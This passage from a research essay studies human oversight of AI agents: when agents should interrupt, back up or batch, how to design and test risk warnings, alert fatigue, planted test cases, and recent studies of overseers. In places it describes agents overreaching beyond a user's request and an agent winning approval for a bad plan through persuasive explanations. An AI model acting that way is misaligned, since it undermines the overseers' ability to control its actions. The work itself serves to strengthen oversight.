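where p is the probability of harm, C is the cost of the interruption, L is the loss, and k is the share of harmful actions that the person would stop when asked. If an interruption costs $10 and a harmful action costs $100,000, a perfect overseer should get a warning whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. With k at that level, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,400. At the 5 percent refusal rate seen after 50 or more requests, it rises to 1 in 500. If too many interruptions make people less careful, each one is also worth less.

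| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic safeguard | It costs little, is easy to undo and removes much of the loss | Save a backup before any change to the live database |
| Batch | Waiting for the next review costs little | List unusual but reversible changes once a day |
| Interruption | The harm is serious, the decision can't wait, and a person has knowledge or authority that the agent lacks | Ask someone to start a rehearsal on customer records |

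Suppose a backup costs $1 and would reduce the loss from a failed change by $400,000. It is worth making whenever the risk of failure is above 1 in 400,000. Almost every backup will turn out to be unnecessary, but the system can make them without warning anyone, much as Starlink satellites avoid collisions without asking anyone. If the agent in the second example had permission to rehearse the change, it should do so without asking and interrupt someone only if the rehearsal found a fault.

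Stopping an agent looks like a reversible safeguard and is usually harmless, but stopping it halfway through a change can leave a database in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it. Someone also has to test that the backups can be restored, because overseers will approve riskier changes if they believe they can undo them. The daily batch should include a count of automatic safeguards, so that people notice if an agent suddenly triggers far more than usual. It should start with the items where a decision could prevent the largest expected loss.

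These rules are inferences from the cost-loss rule and the research on alert fatigue. They need testing on real overseers, whose attention may not have a fixed cost of $10.

### Whether anyone will read it

The first model warning has about 150 words and takes nearly 40 seconds to read. At 60 warnings a day, that is almost 40 minutes of reading, and people would soon start to skim. At five a day, it is about three minutes. Fuller warnings are practical only if most cases are batched or handled by an automatic safeguard.

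The experiments give some idea of how much time displaying uncertainty adds. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people spent about 2.1 minutes per question whether or not the AI's answers expressed doubt. But among people who saw the impersonal wording, answers that expressed doubt took about 23 seconds longer than answers that didn't, and the extra time may have been useful. The displays in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* did not significantly change how long people took. All of these displays were shorter than the model warning.

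A long warning may do more harm by persuading people than by taking up their time. Longer explanations made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more confident without making them better judges, so an agent that writes a long case for its own plan may win approval for a bad one. Short, fixed fields would limit this, especially if software rather than the agent filled in the test results and past failure rates from records.

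If a warning shows one line and puts the rest behind a link, that line has to include the probability, the evidence quality and the useful check, because an overseer may never open the details. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people clicked on the AI's sources for an estimated 3 to 7 percent of questions, even though they reported relying on those sources for 75 to 86 percent. For the second database warning, the line could read: "5 in 1,000 risk of losing addresses, poor evidence: start a 30-minute rehearsal by 4:00 p.m."

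## How to test whether overseers act well on warnings

The two model database warnings give the same risk but recommend different actions. To evaluate this format, researchers would have to test whether overseers who read such warnings make better choices than those who see only "5 in 1,000".

### Calibration, trust and agreement

An agent's warnings can be perfectly calibrated even if overseers approve every action without reading them, because calibration measures only how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

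Trust and confidence are easy to ask about but can be high when performance is poor. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. People failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

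Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure. Researchers often call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the AI's correct recommendations and rejects its incorrect ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this treats all mistakes alike, whether the AI was slightly or far more likely than the person to be right. This measure also depends on hindsight, so an overseer who rightly accepts a risk of 5 in 1,000 is marked wrong if the data happen to disappear. And when harm is rare, an overseer who approves everything without looking will nearly always be marked right.

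### Cost compared with the best policy

A better measure is the expected loss from a person's choices minus the expected loss from the best policy available with the same information. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, illustrate this with the decision to salt a parking lot that may freeze. A person loses 10 points for salting if the lot does not freeze, and 100 for not salting if it does. The chance of freezing is equally likely to be 0.6, 4.8, 10.6 or 15.9 percent.

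Someone who never looks at the forecast does best by never salting, and loses 7.96 points a night on average. Someone who uses it perfectly salts at the two higher probabilities and loses 5.69. The forecast can therefore save at most 2.27 points a night, however it is displayed. Researchers can calculate this before they recruit anyone. If they paid a dollar a night minus a cent for each point lost, a perfect reader would earn 94.3 cents and someone who never looked would earn 92, so participants would have little reason to read the forecast.

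Wu and colleagues separate failure to read a forecast from failure to choose well by calculating how well a rational person could do if she saw only the participant's choices. If a participant salts on exactly the wrong nights, her choices still distinguish the dangerous nights from the safe ones, so a rational person could reverse them and pay only 5.69. The participant's excess cost therefore comes entirely from choosing badly. If the participant never salts, her choices contain no information about the forecast, and Wu and colleagues count her excess cost as failure to read it.

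The method can go wrong when people have only two options. Someone who reads every forecast correctly but salts whenever the chance is above 4 percent, instead of the right threshold of about 9 percent, pays 6.87. The method attributes all of the extra 1.18 to a failure to read the forecasts. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest asking participants what they believe as well as what they choose.

Guo and colleagues use a similar method to measure separately how much people lose by following an AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. They reanalyzed an experiment with law-school admission questions, in which the original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept too many of its answers, but this did little harm. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers to the wrong questions,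 so making people more skeptical in general would hardly have helped.

A choice counts as a mistake only if the person had enough information to do better. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) reviewed 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's choices. Only 10 of the studies gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one version of the task.

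### An experiment with matched warnings

The following design applies these ideas to warnings, with invented costs. Participants are people who review AI agents' work in their jobs. Each oversees an agent that makes changes to a company's database, and sees 40 warnings, one at a time. If a change loses data, it costs the company $100,000. The participant has three options:

- **Act:** An engineer makes the change by hand, which costs $1,000 and removes the danger.
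- **Check:** The company rehearses the change for $250. The engineer takes over if the risk is then above 1 in 100, and otherwise the change goes ahead.
- **Ignore:** The change goes ahead at once.

Each warning gives a risk of 5 or 20 in 1,000, with good or poor evidence behind it. As in the model warnings, a second rehearsal would find only 1 in 50 of the remaining faults when the evidence is good, and a first rehearsal would find four in five when it is poor. The simulation makes data loss equally common in both cases, so the stated risks are calibrated. These are the expected costs, with the best choice in bold:

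| Risk | Evidence | Ignore | Check | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | Good | **$500** | $740 | $1,000 |
| 5 in 1,000 | Poor | $500 | **$354** | $1,000 |
| 20 in 1,000 | Good | $2,000 | $1,250 | **$1,000** |
| 20 in 1,000 | Poor | $2,000 | **$666** | $1,000 |

In the second row, for example, checking costs $250 for the rehearsal, $4 on average for the engineer and $100 for faults the rehearsal misses.

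Each participant sees eight warnings of each kind, plus eight others with a risk of either 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 10. Whatever the evidence, it is best to ignore a warning at the lower risk and act on one at the higher. If these eight were left out, participants could do well without reading the risk, by checking whenever the evidence was poor.

The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of three formats. The short warning gives only the risk. The factual warning adds the quality of the evidence and what a rehearsal would find. The full warning also adds a recommended action, which is wrong for 4 of the 32 matched warnings. The researchers tell all participants the costs, how common each kind of warning is and how much a rehearsal finds in each case. They also tell the full-warning group that some recommendations are wrong.

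An overseer who sees only the short warning does best by ignoring risks of 5 in 1,000 and checking risks of 20 in 1,000, at an average cost of $729. One who also knows the evidence quality can reduce that cost to $630, so that information is worth up to $99 per warning.

The main outcome is each participant's average expected cost over the 32 matched warnings. Researchers should also record response times, how often a participant's choice changes with the evidence, and how often she follows a wrong recommendation. Her pay should depend on her expected cost, because actual losses are mostly luck. If she ignored 32 warnings, each with a 5 in 1,000 risk, her average actual cost would have a standard deviation of about $1,250 from chance alone.

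To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of participants' average costs. If σ is $150 and the smallest saving worth detecting is $50, each group needs 142 people, for a total of 426. The value of σ is a guess that a pilot study should replace. If it were $200, each group would need about 250. Showing each person more warnings would not help much, because the differences between people would remain.

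With 142 people per group, the margin of error for the difference between two formats is about $35. The result counts against the full warning if the whole confidence interval for its saving over the short one is below $50. The recommendation is unnecessary if the factual warning saves as much as the full one, and harmful if people follow wrong recommendations so often that the full warning costs more than the factual one.

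### Scoring sample responses

Four imaginary participants, who all saw the evidence quality, might respond like this:

| Participant | 5 in 1,000, good | 5 in 1,000, poor | 20 in 1,000, good | 20 in 1,000, poor | Average cost | Above the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ignore | Ignore | Act | Act | $750 | $120 |
| Ben | Check | Check | Check | Check | $753 | $123 |
| Carla | Check | Ignore | Check | Act | $873 | $243 |
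| Dev | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | $1,250 | $620 |

Ana uses the risk but not the evidence, and Ben uses neither. Their costs are nearly the same because Ben's rehearsals save a lot when the evidence is poor. Carla responds to the evidence but in the wrong direction, perhaps because she thinks good evidence makes a check more useful.

Choices alone don't show why Ana ignored the second warning. The researchers should ask overseers what share of faults a rehearsal would find, after a random fifth of the warnings. If Ana says 1 in 50, she misread the warning, and ignoring it was the right choice given what she believed. Clearer wording might prevent that mistake. If she says 4 in 5, she read the warning correctly but still made a choice that cost $146 more than checking, which calls for training or a recommendation.

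### When harmful cases are rare

Three of the four kinds of matched warnings in this experiment call for a response, but very few actions in real work do. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

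The leading explanation, described in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), is that searchers have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up the search. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, although their ability to tell targets from other objects changes little. They also look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

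Demanding more evidence can be sensible. If b is the base rate, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, the cheapest policy is to raise the alarm when the evidence is more than

[(1 − b)/b] × (F/M)

times as likely with a target as without one. If both errors cost the same, this threshold is 1 at a base rate of 50 percent and 99 at a base rate of 1 percent. But if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold at 1 percent is also 1. A higher miss rate is therefore a fault only when the costs don't justify it, which is another reason to score overseers by cost.

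Feedback seems to strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each case whether they had been right. Overseers get similar feedback when nearly every action they approve turns out to be harmless. But Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis covers base rates of 1 to 30 percent, far above the 1 in 10,000 that an overseer might face.

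### Inserting artificial cases

Real weapons rarely appear in baggage, so airports use artificial threats to measure how well screeners detect them. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener responds as she would to a real threat, then sees a message that it was artificial.

It is less clear whether inserted cases help people find real ones. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection over double screening.

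Any gain in vigilance may also be brief. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks had a defect that made the automatic checks fail. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Planted test cases can change the behavior they are meant to measure. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 actions a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. She will see a real harmful action about once every 100 days. If her employer plants one a day, she will see about 100 planted cases for every real one. She may become more alert, or start to assume that any dangerous command is a test. A planted case should therefore look real until she has responded, and the software must never carry out the planted action. The employer should also leave planted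 cases out of the base rates that appear in warnings.

Planted cases also show only how well overseers detect the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. People who rated 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) agreed only moderately about which were risky. If researchers plant only cases that everyone considers dangerous, they will learn little about how overseers handle the difficult ones.

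Overseers should know that tests take place, but not when. A secret test can show how people behave when they don't expect one, but it works only until they find out, and it may then damage their trust in the employer. If testing is permanent and everyone knows about it, overseers always work with the possibility of a test in mind, so the measured detection rate applies to their normal work. By planting one case a day for 60 working days, an employer could estimate a single overseer's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points if the true rate is 80 percent.

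### Why fatigue takes weeks to measure

An experiment that lasts an hour or two can measure fatigue, but not the effect of weeks of warnings that nearly all prove false. Overseers may form habits slowly, and a night's sleep may undo some of the fatigue that the experiment measures.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the best long-term data. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between people's first and last tenths of reviews. Meanwhile, approvals of human-written code in the same projects declined.

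Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if they were finding fewer faults. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the study did not measure code quality.

Planted cases could separate the two explanations, fatigue and justified trust. Over six weeks, researchers could give one group of overseers 10 false alarms a day and another group 60, and plant the same harmful actions in both groups' work on random days. If detection fell more in the group with 60, that would be evidence of fatigue. If approvals rose but overseers kept catching the planted cases, their growing trust would look justified. The experiment would also test a prediction from the simulations in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, where sending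 every action to a tiring reviewer was less safe than sending only some.

### What to record in real use

Once a warning system is in use, its records can show whether overseers respond differently from the people in the experiment. Each entry should include the warning's text and how many other warnings the overseer had received that day.

| What to record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
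|---|---|---|
| Time between opening a warning and answering it | Answers too fast for anyone to have read the warning | A slow answer may mean an interruption |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Whether people disagree with the agent more when its evidence is poor | A low rate is right if nearly all actions are safe |
| Checks requested and their results | Whether people check when the result could change their decision | People may skip useful checks because they are slow |
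| Later outcomes | Whether the stated risks are accurate | Blocked actions have no outcome |

Tests should record how long a warning waits separately from how long someone works on it. In the code reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues think probably reflects longer queues, not closer reading. Time spent on a task is also hard to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people took 10.8 minutes on average when they dealt with a hidden defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it. Counting keystrokes would be worse, since people who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing.

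A test should record outcomes in more detail than "harm" or "no harm". When Anthropic compared real sessions, it had a model give each one two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A company could use similar scales, but people should check a sample of the model's scores.

### Outcomes that an intervention hides

When an overseer blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done. If analysts judge the warnings only by the approved actions, they may conclude that accurate warnings exaggerate the risk.

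Suppose an agent issues 10,000 warnings, each stating a 5 in 1,000 risk of harm, and 50 of the actions are harmful. Overseers block 2,000 actions, including 42 of the harmful ones. The other 8,000 go ahead and cause harm 8 times, a rate of 1 in 1,000. An analyst who saw only the actions that went ahead would think the warnings overstated the risk fivefold. If she lowered the stated risks to match, overseers would block fewer actions and more harm would get through.

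To avoid this, the company can replay a random sample of blocked actions on an isolated copy of the database. If it replays 500 of the 2,000 and 10 lose data, about 40 of the blocked actions were probably harmful. Adding the 8 known cases gives 48 in 10,000, close to the stated risk. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate is probably between about 30 and 80 in 10,000, which rules out the analyst's figure. The sample has to be random because overseers would tend to pick the actions they found most suspicious.

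Some actions, such as emailing customers, can't be replayed realistically. The company could ask experts to judge a sample of these without knowing what the overseer decided, although the experts may disagree. If the possible harm is small and reversible, the company could also let a few randomly chosen blocked actions go ahead.

Automatic safeguards hide outcomes too. If a backup restores lost data within a minute, the record should include both the loss and the recovery. Recording only "no loss" would make the action look safe, and someone might later decide that the backup was unnecessary.

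### What recent studies have tested

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have carried out parts of this design. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and asked the user about the rest. The third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. Each rule allowed the action, prohibited it or required approval.

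The group that wrote rules blocked 40 percent of the excessive actions, while those who decided on every action blocked 60 percent and those who had the model's help blocked 54 percent. The rule writers had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. There was no reliable evidence that they felt less in control than the other groups. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan put all the later recruits in the group that wrote rules.

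It is also unclear how many of these approvals were mistakes. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about an unrequested call to the airport approved it, and the call might have been useful. The study counted actions outside the task but did not rate how harmful each one was, so it can't show how far people's choices were from the best policy.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display of an agent's actions and assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

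This table shows which parts of the design each study included:

| Study | Compared formats or permission designs | Used known errors | Made errors rare | Lasted weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Yes | Yes | No, 7 of 18 actions | No |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | No | Yes | No, 4 of 6 tasks | No |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yu and colleagues | No | No | Unknown | Yes |
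| Anthropic | Human review against a classifier | Yes | One per session | No |

None of these studies gave people matched warnings with different evidence or compared the losses from their choices with those under the best policy. Most also looked at only the agent's finished work or only its requests for permission, and people may be careful about one and careless about the other. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61 percent of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code also said they often approved some kinds of action without a close look.

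Anthropic's experiment with planted commands would be the easiest to extend. Randomizing when the dangerous command appeared would show whether fatigue caused the fall in refusals. Adding a stated risk, an evidence rating and the option to check would let researchers compare warning formats.
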